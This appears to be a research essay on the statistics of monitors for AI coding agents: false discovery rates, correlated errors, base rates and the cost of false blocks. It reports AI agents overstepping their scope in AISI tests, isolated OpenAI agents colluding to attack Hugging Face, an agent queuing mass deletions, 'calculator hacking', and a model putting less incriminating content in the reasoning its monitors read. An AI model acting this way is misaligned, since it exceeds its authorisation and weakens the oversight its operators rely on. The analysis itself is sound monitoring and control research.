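| Chance of refusing a harmless retry (s) | Three refusals in a row, per action | Sessions stopped this way |
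|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent) | 6.4 in 100 million | 1 in 156,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 25,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 1 in 310 | 28% |

Anthropic hasn't published s, but it says that the agent usually finds an alternative path after a false positive. This suggests that s is well below 90%, though it's hard to be more precise. An agent that changes its approach has a better chance of approval than one that repeats the command with a different option.

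Correlation also affects how often a harmless session reaches the limit of twenty refusals. If errors were independent, a session of 100 harmless calls would practically never reach it. With ρ at 0.1, about 1 such session in 400 would, unless three refusals in a row stopped the agent first.

Retries can also make the FPR higher in live use than on recorded calls. Recordings of sessions where the monitor could not refuse calls contain no retries. In live use, 100 harmless actions would lead on average to 0.4 first refusals and, if s is one half, 0.2 second refusals and 0.1 third ones. That makes 0.7 refusals in about 100.6 calls, an FPR of 0.7% instead of 0.4%. The rule N × FPR holds only if the FPR includes the retries.

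### What a second flag adds

If the monitor refuses the same action twice, a user may take the second refusal as confirmation that something is wrong. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, one refusal by auto mode raises the probability of misbehaviour to 2%. If the second refusal were independent evidence, it would again multiply the odds by 208, raising the probability to 81%.

When the agent retries the same action, a second refusal is much weaker evidence of misbehaviour. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that the monitor refuses a misbehaving retry divided by the probability, s, that it refuses a harmless one. The first probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1/s. If the monitor refuses half of all harmless retries, the second refusal can at most double the odds of misbehaviour, raising the probability from 2% to about 4%. A third refusal can at most double the odds again,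 raising the probability to about 8%. At least 92% of the cases where Claude Code stopped the agent after three such refusals would then involve harmless actions.

The rule may still be a good one. After three refusals, the agent is probably stuck whether or not the action is harmless, and a user who knows what was intended can judge whether it is. But the user shouldn't count the refusals as three separate reasons for suspicion. Refusals of different actions for different reasons are better evidence, because a single misreading is less likely to explain them all.

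The same issue arises when two different monitors judge the same call. Let α₁ and α₂ be their FPRs, and let r be the correlation between their errors on harmless calls. The probability that both wrongly flag a harmless call is

joint FPR = α₁α₂ + r√(α₁(1 − α₁)α₂(1 − α₂))

The first term is the joint false positive rate if the monitors' errors are independent. The second is the covariance of the errors, which is r times the product of their standard deviations. Two independent monitors with FPRs of 1% would both flag 0.01% of harmless calls. If r is 0.3, they both flag 0.31%, about 31 times as many. Requiring both monitors to agree would therefore remove about two thirds of the first monitor's false alarms, while the operator may have expected it to remove 99%.

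If the operator acts when either monitor raises a flag, correlation reduces the number of false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless calls would together flag 1.99% of them if their errors were independent, and 1.69% if r were 0.3. Ulvila and Gaffney assumed independent errors in their calculation for two intrusion detectors, so their result may overstate how many false alarms such a pair would raise.

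A low r can be misleading when the two FPRs differ. Suppose auto mode's second stage would wrongly block 0.5% of ordinary harmless calls if it judged all of them. The first stage flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together block 0.4%. The formula then gives an r of only 0.18, although the first stage also flags four fifths of the second stage's false positives. Even if it flagged all of them, r would be no higher than 0.23, because the second stage would still allow most of the harmless calls that the first stage flags. Reporting the joint FPR is therefore safer than reporting r alone.

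The joint FPR is fairly easy to measure. In 10,000 independent harmless calls, two monitors that each have a 1% FPR would both flag about one call if their errors were independent, and about 31 if the correlation between their errors were 0.3. The errors are probably more correlated when both monitors use the same language model and read the same transcript. A monitor that checks different evidence, such as what the command did in an isolated copy of the project, is more likely to err on different calls.

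### What Gusto's 10% leaves open

Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 include a denial. Even if someone established that every denial was false and that the FPR was exactly 0.4%, this would not determine how many false denials Gusto's developers see. Two very different situations fit the figure:

| Harmless calls judged per session | ρ | Sessions with a false denial | False denials per 1,000 sessions |
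|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0 | 10% | about 100 |
| 150 | 0.1 | 10% | about 600 |

To tell these apart, Gusto would need to count the calls the monitor judged and denied in each session. Marking which denials followed an earlier denial of the same action would also help, since retries could produce much of the bunching.

If reviewers check only a sample of the denials, the share they find to be false will depend on how they draw the sample. Suppose 100 sessions include a denial. In 90 of these, the monitor makes one correct denial. In the other 10, it misreads the user's instructions and makes 15 false denials each. A reviewer who samples at random from all 240 denials will find that about 63% are false. A reviewer who picks at random from the 100 sessions and reads one denial from each will find that about 10% are false. The first figure is the FDR per denial, and the second is the share of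 sessions with a denial that contain a false one. Gusto would need both figures to tell whether its monitor is wrong in many sessions or repeatedly wrong in a few.

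## Misbehaviour that arrives together and misses that repeat

Misbehaviour can cluster, just as false denials do. A company's agents may behave well for months and then misbehave in hundreds of sessions on the same afternoon. The average base rate can be accurate over the whole period and still be a poor guide to the flags on any given day.

### One bad day in a hundred

A hypothetical company's agents make a million tool calls a day. Its monitor has auto mode's error rates from March 2026, an FPR of 0.4% and a TPR of 83%. No agent misbehaves on 99 of 100 days, but on the remaining day 1% of the calls are misbehaviour.

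| | Misbehaving calls | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 99 quiet days | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 100% |
| The bad day | 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 32% |
| All 100 days together | 10,000 | 8,300 | 399,960 | 98% |

Over the 100 days, 1 call in 10,000 is misbehaviour, and the formula gives an FDR of 98% for that base rate. But no single day has that FDR. Every flag is false on the quiet days, and about two in three are correct on the bad day. A reviewer who had learned to expect one correct flag in 49 would be badly prepared for the only day when the flags matter.

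Averaging the 100 daily proportions gives another figure, 99.3%. It is higher because each day has the same weight, even though the bad day produced three times as many flags as a quiet one. A flag picked at random from all 408,260 has a 98% chance of being false, while the expected share of false flags on a day picked at random is 99.3%. Two teams could therefore correctly report either figure from the same logs.

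Axelsson assumed two intrusions every day. With a perfect TPR and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, about two in three alarms were real. If all 200 intrusions from 100 days came on one day instead, that day would have 200 real alarms and about one false one, while every alarm on the other 99 days would be false.

### What a surge in flags shows

We can count a day's flags even though we don't know its base rate in advance. The monitor raises about 4,000 flags on a quiet day and 12,260 on the bad one. Chance can't explain the difference, because the standard deviation of the daily count is about 63 if false alarms are independent and about 210 if they cluster within sessions as in the earlier example (100 calls per session, ρ = 0.1). The surge is therefore evidence that something has changed, and a flag on that day deserves more weight than one on a quiet day.

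The change may be harmless, though. Suppose the company moves its code to a new server and nobody adds the server to the monitor's list of trusted destinations. The monitor then blocks ordinary pushes. If its FPR rises to 1.226%, a million harmless calls produce 12,260 flags, as many as on the bad day, and all of them are false.

How much a surge should raise suspicion depends on how often misbehaviour and harmless changes each cause one. If harmless changes cause surges of this size three times as often as misbehaviour does, 83% of the flags on surge days are false. That is well above the 32% on the bad day, but a flag on a surge day is still about eight times as likely to be correct as the pooled figure implies.

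Reading a few flags can quickly show whether misbehaviour caused the surge. If it did, and reviewers draw five flags at random, the chance that all five are false is about 1 in 280. They should draw from the whole pool, because taking one flag per session could miss misbehaviour concentrated in a few busy sessions. A pattern among the flags, such as a single destination, is weaker evidence because misbehaviour with a single cause would also produce a pattern.

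When false alarms cluster, a normal count is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. It would take about 230 misbehaving calls in the million to raise the daily count by three standard deviations if false alarms are independent, and about 750 if they cluster as above, while a smaller number could be mistaken for ordinary daily variation.

A constant source of flags can also hide real errors. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), monitors that each looked at a single run raised about 46 low-severity findings per run, with a standard deviation of 1. Runs with task errors looked the same as clean runs because structural defects in the system set off the monitors in both.

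### Why agents misbehave together

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, so a situation that leads one copy to overstep will often lead another to do the same. Sessions may also share instructions, so one badly worded prompt can cause misbehaviour in all of them. Within a session, one bad step often leads to the next. For example, an agent that has taken a password it shouldn't have will probably use it. Agents that can communicate may also draw each other into the same behaviour.

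In a cybersecurity test described in its August 2026 *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

The unsanctioned actions are clustered by model and by run. They occurred in 8% of runs overall but in 21% of Mythos 5's runs. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had been spread at random over its 43 runs, they would have occurred in about 14 different runs instead of 9. AISI says that most of the cases arose from one sustained line of activity by one agent. It also identifies a cause shared by a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. The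 prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

These are small numbers from a test with open internet access and the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Even a monitor that flagged agents at random from those 1,200 would have been right about 58% of the time.

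The 58% isn't the base rate for the whole test, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 10,000, then at most 7% took part. The agents' decisions were also far from independent. Many of those that looked for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given an impossible task. Of 30 agents that METR examined at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

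Clustering makes a base rate much harder to estimate. In the 100-day example, the company has 10,000 bad calls among 100 million. If the calls were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the base rate would run from 0.98 to 1.02 in 10,000. But the company has seen only one bad day in 100, which is compatible with a true frequency of bad days anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. If 1% of calls were bad on every bad day, the long-run base rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Counting more calls on the same days would hardly narrow this range.

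### Misses with a shared cause

A session with several bad calls gives the monitor several chances to flag one, but how much this helps depends on whether the monitor's misses are independent. Suppose an agent makes five bad calls, and the monitor misses each with probability 17%. If the misses are independent, the monitor misses all five with probability 0.17⁵, or about once in 7,000 sessions. If a single misreading of what the user allowed causes every miss, it misses all five 17% of the time.

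The beta-binomial model from the previous section also covers the cases in between. Here ρ is the correlation between misses on bad calls, which may differ from the correlation between false alarms.

| ρ for misses | Sessions in which all five bad calls escape | Average misses per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 7,000 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 450 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 21 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 0.85 |

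The average number of misses and the long-run FDR are the same in every row. Correlation matters most when a single flag is enough to stop the agent before it does serious harm. If the first bad call does all the damage, correlation makes no difference, because the monitor misses that call 17% of the time in every row.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in auto mode, the monitor misjudged the user's consent, which suggests that misses share a cause. For example, the monitor might treat the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for a new one. That approval stays in the transcript, so the monitor reads it again before each later call. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the monitor's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

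This finding doesn't measure how correlated misses are within a session, because the monitor could misjudge consent in many sessions without repeating the mistake in any of them. Anthropic also doesn't say whether any of its 52 overeager actions came from the same session. To measure the correlation, a tester would need sessions with at least two bad calls each. With a miss rate of 17%, the monitor would miss both calls in a pair 2.9% of the time if misses were independent, and 17% of the time if they always occurred together.

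The difference also affects how much reassurance a session without flags provides. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 contains five bad calls and the rest contain none. If misses are independent, about 1 unflagged session in 7 million is bad. If they share a single cause, it is about 1 in 5,900. (False alarms on the harmless calls hardly change this comparison, since both kinds of session have them.)

Adding a second monitor helps less if it tends to miss the same bad calls as the first. Two monitors that each miss 17% of bad calls would both miss 2.9% of them if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.39 between their misses, they would both miss 8.4%.

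That correlation comes from a different task, in which language models judge text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models 1,000 items to label. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. About half of these shared mistakes were wrong verdicts of "contradiction", so the judges also tended to err in the same direction.

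Choosing a different model may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges choosing the better of two answers, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. In one comparison, judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. The different models made more independent errors, but still shared many. None of these judges was looking for misbehaviour, so the figures show only that such correlations are plausible for monitors.

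### When false alarms rise with the base rate

Flags are not necessarily more trustworthy in the kinds of work where misbehaviour clusters, because the monitor may also raise more false alarms there. Security work is a likely example. If a developer asks an agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own login system, the agent's commands may be nearly identical to those it would use against someone else's system without permission. Misbehaviour is probably more common in such work than in ordinary coding, but harmless calls are also harder to recognise.

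Here is an invented million calls in which the overall FPR is about 0.4% and the overall base rate is 1 in 10,000:

| | Ordinary coding | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Misbehaving calls | 50 | 50 |
| FPR | 0.3% | 10% |
| False flags | 2,970 | 995 |
| Correct flags, with a TPR of 83% | about 42 | about 42 |
| FDR | 98.6% | 96% |

In security work, 1 call in 200 is misbehaviour, about 100 times the rate in ordinary coding. Yet 96% of the security flags are false, because the FPR there is 25 times the overall FPR of 0.4%. Combining the overall FPR with the security base rate would give an estimate of only 49%.

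By the odds form, at a fixed TPR, a flag is more likely to be correct only if the odds of misbehaviour rise by a larger factor than the FPR. In this example, the odds of misbehaviour before a flag rise about 100-fold and the FPR rises 33-fold, so the odds that a flag is correct only triple. A drop in the TPR could cancel that gain. If the monitor caught only 30% of misbehaviour in security work, 98.5% of its flags there would be false, about the same as in ordinary coding.

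The base rate and the FPR can both be high, as they were when Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on ambiguous tasks. More than half of the judged actions were misbehaviour, and the FPR was about 80 times the one Anthropic measured on ordinary work.

*ConfGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with a monitor for AI agents that predict when machines will need maintenance. One method of setting the monitor's thresholds was meant to keep the false alarm rate below 5%. It did so on average for machine records that stopped at a random point, but the rate averaged 9.8% for records that continued until the machine failed. Another method kept the rate between 2.1% and 3.4%, as long as the machines used to set the thresholds came from the same mix as the machines in use. A monitor for coding agents would likewise need test calls from each kind of work it will monitor.

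A high FPR takes fairly few calls to measure. If a tester finds 20 false alarms in 200 independent harmless calls from security work, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 15%, which rules out using the overall 0.4% there. Measuring an FPR of 0.3% in ordinary coding with the same relative precision would take several thousand calls.

### A new model needs a new base rate

The base rate also depends on the model behind the agent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 produced various kinds of bad output in ChatGPT. A grading model applied the same criteria to each version. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

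| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Some rates doubled or tripled from one version to the next while others fell, so no single correction would update them all. If a monitor for hateful replies had a likelihood ratio of 208, about one flag in 43 would be correct with GPT-5 and about one in 14 with GPT-5.1, even if the monitor stayed the same. (The table gives rates of flags by the grading model, so some of the differences may come from its errors.)

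An estimate can also go out of date while a version is still in use. In the typical category, the rate varied more during a version's deployment than between successive versions, although the largest changes came between versions. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the causes are hard to separate.

They also tried to predict the rates before a release. They took real conversations with the old version, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new version write the next reply. The share of bad replies was their forecast of the new version's rate. For GPT-5.4, these forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the old rates would continue. The forecasts were better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which is where an operator most needs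 a new estimate.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the monitor had a likelihood ratio of 208, an operator who relied on the forecast would expect about one flag in 280 to be correct, when the true figure would be one in 15. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system, which they may be able to reduce.

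Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so measuring GPT-5 could not have given a base rate for it. Simulation can reveal such a new behaviour if it is common enough, but a simulation of 1 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million.

A misbehaviour rate from one test can't be assumed to apply to another, even for the same model. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted prohibited or out-of-scope actions in 12.6% of runs in a set of AISI's cybersecurity tests, compared with 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. In the test behind AISI's incident report, Sol took unsanctioned actions in one run out of 35, or 3%. In an OpenAI test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. These tests differ in their definitions and their tasks, and an operator's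 own tasks may resemble none of them.

Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, went beyond the target in 0% of cases on OpenAI's test. An operator still shouldn't set Astra's base rate to zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A change in the number of flags is also hard to interpret when the model changes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, which would fit OpenAI's other alignment tests. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. If the TPR had halved, the number of correct flags would have halved even if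 the two models misbehaved equally often.

With an FPR of 0.4%, a TPR of 83% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, halving the misbehaviour would reduce the flags per million calls only from about 4,083 to 4,041, because nearly all of them would be false. If most of Sol's flags were false, Astra's harmless actions must also have set off the monitor less often for the flags to fall by half. Reviewers could check this by examining a sample of flags from each model, but they would also need to test the monitor on known misbehaviour by Astra to learn whether the monitor's TPR had fallen.

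## When a high false discovery rate is acceptable

Whether to switch off a monitor with a measured FDR of 98% depends on how much trouble a false flag causes and how much harm a correct one prevents.

### The cost rule

Let C_false be the cost of blocking a harmless call, such as the time the agent loses in finding another way. Let C_miss be the cost of letting a misbehaving call run, counting only harm that a block would have prevented. If a call is misbehaviour with probability p, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_false, and letting it run has an expected cost of p·C_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when p·C_miss exceeds (1 − p)·C_false, which rearranges to

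p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This is Ulvila and Gaffney's rule for answering intrusion alarms, expressed as a probability instead of odds. For example, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block, blocking is the better choice whenever the chance of misbehaviour is above 1%.

The rule also applies to a whole set of blocks. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, auto mode makes about 4,000 false blocks and 83 correct ones per million calls. Having the monitor is better than having none if 83·C_miss is more than 4,000·C_false, so preventing one harm must matter more than avoiding about 48 false blocks. This is an average over all the blocks, and calls that only just triggered the monitor are less likely to be misbehaviour. Blocking those calls may do more harm than good even if the monitor is beneficial overall.

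C_miss is also an average, and a few bad cases can account for most of it. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. If a retry costs 10 cents, the 4,000 false blocks cost $400 in total, and this one correct block probably saved more than that. The monitor would then have been worth having even if the other 82 correct blocks had prevented no losses.

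People can easily set C_miss too high by counting harm that a block doesn't prevent. If a colleague has a copy of a deleted branch, the harm from the deletion is the time it takes to restore the branch, not the value of the work. A block prevents no harm if the agent gets the same result by another route after the refusal.

### A retry or a lost run

Anthropic says that it would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false positive in auto mode ended the session instead of costing one retry. The cost rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a retry costs 10 cents and losing an unattended run costs $50:

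| What a false block leads to | Average cost of a false block | Harm that a correct block must prevent on average |
|---|---|---|
| One retry | $0.10 | about $5 |
| A retry, and the loss of the run in a quarter of cases | about $12.60 | about $600 |
| The loss of the run every time | $50 | about $2,400 |

The middle row is for an agent running from a script and a monitor that refuses half of all harmless retries. Claude Code stops such an agent after three refusals in a row. The FDR is 98% in every row, but the harm needed to justify the monitor varies by a factor of about 500.

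When a user is present, Claude Code asks for approval instead of ending the run. A false alarm then delays the agent until the user answers, which could take a few seconds if the user is watching or a whole night if they have gone to bed.

### The case against: attention is limited

The cost rule assumes that each false flag does the same amount of harm, however many there are. That assumption fails if a person has to read the flags, because every false flag takes up attention that a real case may need.

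At five minutes each, 4,083 flags take about 340 hours to review, or about 4 hours for each real case. Auto mode avoids this work by sending its refusals back to the agent, but an offline monitor with the same error rates would create it. A reviewer with 40 hours could read 480 flags. If those flags were chosen at random, they would include about 10 of the 83 real cases, so the monitor and reviewer together would catch about 10% of misbehaviour, although the monitor alone flags 83%.

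*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security research, defines the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. That rate would be 88% here. The survey treats a rate higher than a site can tolerate as one sign of alert fatigue.

With a backlog like this, each false flag costs five minutes of wages and also takes time the reviewer could have spent on a real flag. Removing half of the false flags would let the same reviewer see about 19 real cases instead of 10.

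The monitor may still take up less of the user's attention than the alternative. Without auto mode, Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each command. These permission prompts work like a flag on every call, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 99.99% of them are false alarms. Even at five seconds each, a million prompts would take about 1,400 hours. Anthropic tried to find out, using paid testers, whether people catch enough danger to justify that time.

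### What the tester study can show

In that August 2026 study, the 1,053 testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

Auto mode and the testers both stopped 137 of the commands. Auto mode alone stopped another 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, so having the testers check everything that auto mode approved would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, which suggests that the missed commands were also harder for people to recognise.

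Anthropic commissioned the study and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose and may have been less careful than developers usually are. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. The result is good evidence that people clicking through prompts on someone else's project miss most dangerous commands, but weaker evidence about a developer who reads every command closely. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for that kind of developer.

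Because the study didn't measure false blocks, a tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored as well as the real testers. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, a refusal would have multiplied the odds that a prompt was dangerous by about 4.5, but Anthropic doesn't report their actual rate.

The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret for the same reason. The testers may have become worse at recognising danger or less willing to refuse anything. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures also come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If the position wasn't random, people who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who got past 50 prompts.

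Anthropic also points out that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many do so by reflex. But a perfectly careful user would also approve at least 97% if fewer than 3% of prompts are for dangerous commands, so users' settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Some may have a good reason, such as working in an isolated environment. Frequent interruptions may have led the rest to remove a check altogether, which is close to what Axelsson feared would happen with intrusion alarms.

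### Rarity without false alarms

People miss rare things even when no alarm has misled them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked observers to look for a tool in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

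Experts also miss more cases when cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 12% of cancers when cancers were common in the set of images, and 30% of the same cancers when cancers were as rare as in clinical work.

Most of these experiments use targets that are far more common than misbehaviour by agents may be. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an exception, a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may be because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like.

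Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people are more reluctant to say that one is present, but aren't reliably worse at telling targets from other things. Their false alarms usually fall along with their correct detections, as would happen if someone raised a monitor's threshold. This reluctance increased more when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. The increase was also larger in small studies than in large ones, so publication bias may have exaggerated it.

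People may also miss rare targets because they stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the trials, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. They relied on people's own reports and didn't control when minds wandered, so the claim that mind wandering causes the extra misses is less secure than the finding that people miss more when targets are rare.

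Either explanation could apply to someone approving a sixtieth harmless command. The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked, and it also increased false alarms. An operator could similarly plant known misbehaviour among the flags, but would have to allow for extra false alarms from reviewers.

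### Separating rarity from false alarms

These experiments had no monitor, so they measure the effect of rarity alone. A reviewer who sees only flagged calls can't easily separate that effect from the effect of false alarms, because real cases become rarer among the flags as more flags are false. But even with an FDR of 98%, real cases are about 200 times as common among the flags as among all calls. Considering rarity alone, reviewing flags that are nearly all false should therefore be easier than reading unflagged calls.

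False alarms could also do harm by making reviewers distrust the monitor. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same calls, 2% of them misbehaviour, and telling only one group that a monitor had flagged them all. If that group missed more of the real cases after many false flags, distrust would be a likely cause. Giving a third group ten times as many calls, with the same share of misbehaviour, would show how much a heavier workload increases the share of real cases missed.

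Field research on security analysts doesn't settle the matter. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic studied analysts' views of alarms in *99% False Positives* (2022), and argued that making alarms easier to interpret would reduce "alarm burnout" and improve decisions. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (2019), Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts at security operations centres, the teams that handle such alarms, and found that the two groups disagreed about what was going wrong. According to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), Kokulu and colleagues argued that false positives had no significant effect on how the centres operated. By contrast, the survey of alert screening describes the low base rate of real attacks as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

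Interviews can show whether analysts find false alarms exhausting, but not how many real attacks they miss as a result. We need that number to calculate the review time per real case found. If the reviewer recognises every real case among the 4,083 flags, each one takes about 4 hours to find. That rises to about 6 hours if the reviewer misses 30%, as the mammographers did, and to about 30 hours if the reviewer recognises only 13.6%, as the testers did.

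### A robot that resets too often

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor's alarms are worth acting on when the agent is a robot. They tested monitors on simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One monitor raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while. The response to an alarm is to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again.

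In the main test, about 14% of attempts would have failed without intervention. The monitor caught 88% of these failures and wrongly flagged 7.25% of the attempts that would have succeeded. By the counting formula, about 34% of its alarms were false. That is far lower than auto mode's 98%, but acting on the alarms still gave worse results than ignoring them. Acting on them would have improved results only if the false alarm rate had been no higher than 1.01%.

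The reason is that a false alarm loses much more than a correct alarm saves. A failed attempt runs until it times out, and the robot then has to reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining time. On average this was 87 of the attempt's 220 steps, worth about 0.09 resets under the researchers' assumptions. A false alarm ends an attempt that would have succeeded, so the robot needs an extra reset and has to repeat the task, a total loss equivalent to about 1.24 resets. With these values, the rule requires a precision of 1.24/(1.24 + 0.09), or 93%, so acting on the alarms is worthwhile only if fewer than about 7% of them are false.

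With a second robot model, the monitor's false alarm rate was 7.04%, above the limit of 0.45%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the start, the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3% in these tests. The monitors did better on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms was not reliably better than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

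Responding to an alarm with a short scripted recovery movement instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13, but the main tests still did not show that intervening was better. A higher base rate of failure can also make intervening worthwhile. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened one of the robot models so that 34% of attempts failed, acting on one monitor's alarms cost slightly less than ignoring them.

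The researchers chose the costs themselves, and the only failures were timeouts. If a missed failure could break the robot or injure someone, C_miss would be much larger and many more false alarms would be acceptable.

### The same flag can help one model and harm another

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, applies the same reasoning to monitors that look for mistakes in a language model's working. When the monitor flags a step, it inserts a note giving the model's confidence in that step as 10%. The note may lead the model to correct the step if it is wrong, but may also lead it to abandon sound reasoning if the step is right.

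Theron measured both effects in four fairly small models solving maths problems, comparing the 10% note with one that gave 95%. The gain and the loss are both changes in the share of problems solved, so the calculation needs no price for a mistake. The required precision is the loss on sound steps divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which has the same form as the cost rule. These results are for prompts that also told the model to recheck its work when confidence was low:

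| Model | Gain when the step is wrong | Loss when the step is right | Precision required | Highest FDR at which acting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 points | 9.1 points | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 points | 5.8 points | 27.7% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 points | 22.8 points | 58.9% | 41.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 points | 11.0 points | 81.4% | 18.6% |

A monitor that is wrong in half of its flags would help the first two models and harm the other two. The required precision also depends on the prompt. Removing the instruction to recheck raises it to 44.6% for Phi-4 and lowers it to 67.3% for Mistral.

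The 20.5% figure for Phi-4 is the least certain, because the measured loss on sound steps was not statistically significant. Theron also didn't test a real monitor. The calculation assumes that a correct flag marks exactly the first wrong step, and a later flag might help less.

### Which costs an operator needs to know

An FDR of 34% was too high for the robot, while 98% may be acceptable for auto mode. To judge whether an FDR is acceptable, an operator needs to know what happens after a false flag and what a correct flag prevents. If people read the flags, the operator also needs to know how often they still recognise a real case after a long run of false flags.

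The harm from a false flag is usually the easiest of these to measure. For auto mode, an operator could use session logs to see how long agents take to recover from a false refusal and how many runs end because of one. The harm also includes developers turning the monitor off, because it then prevents nothing in their sessions.

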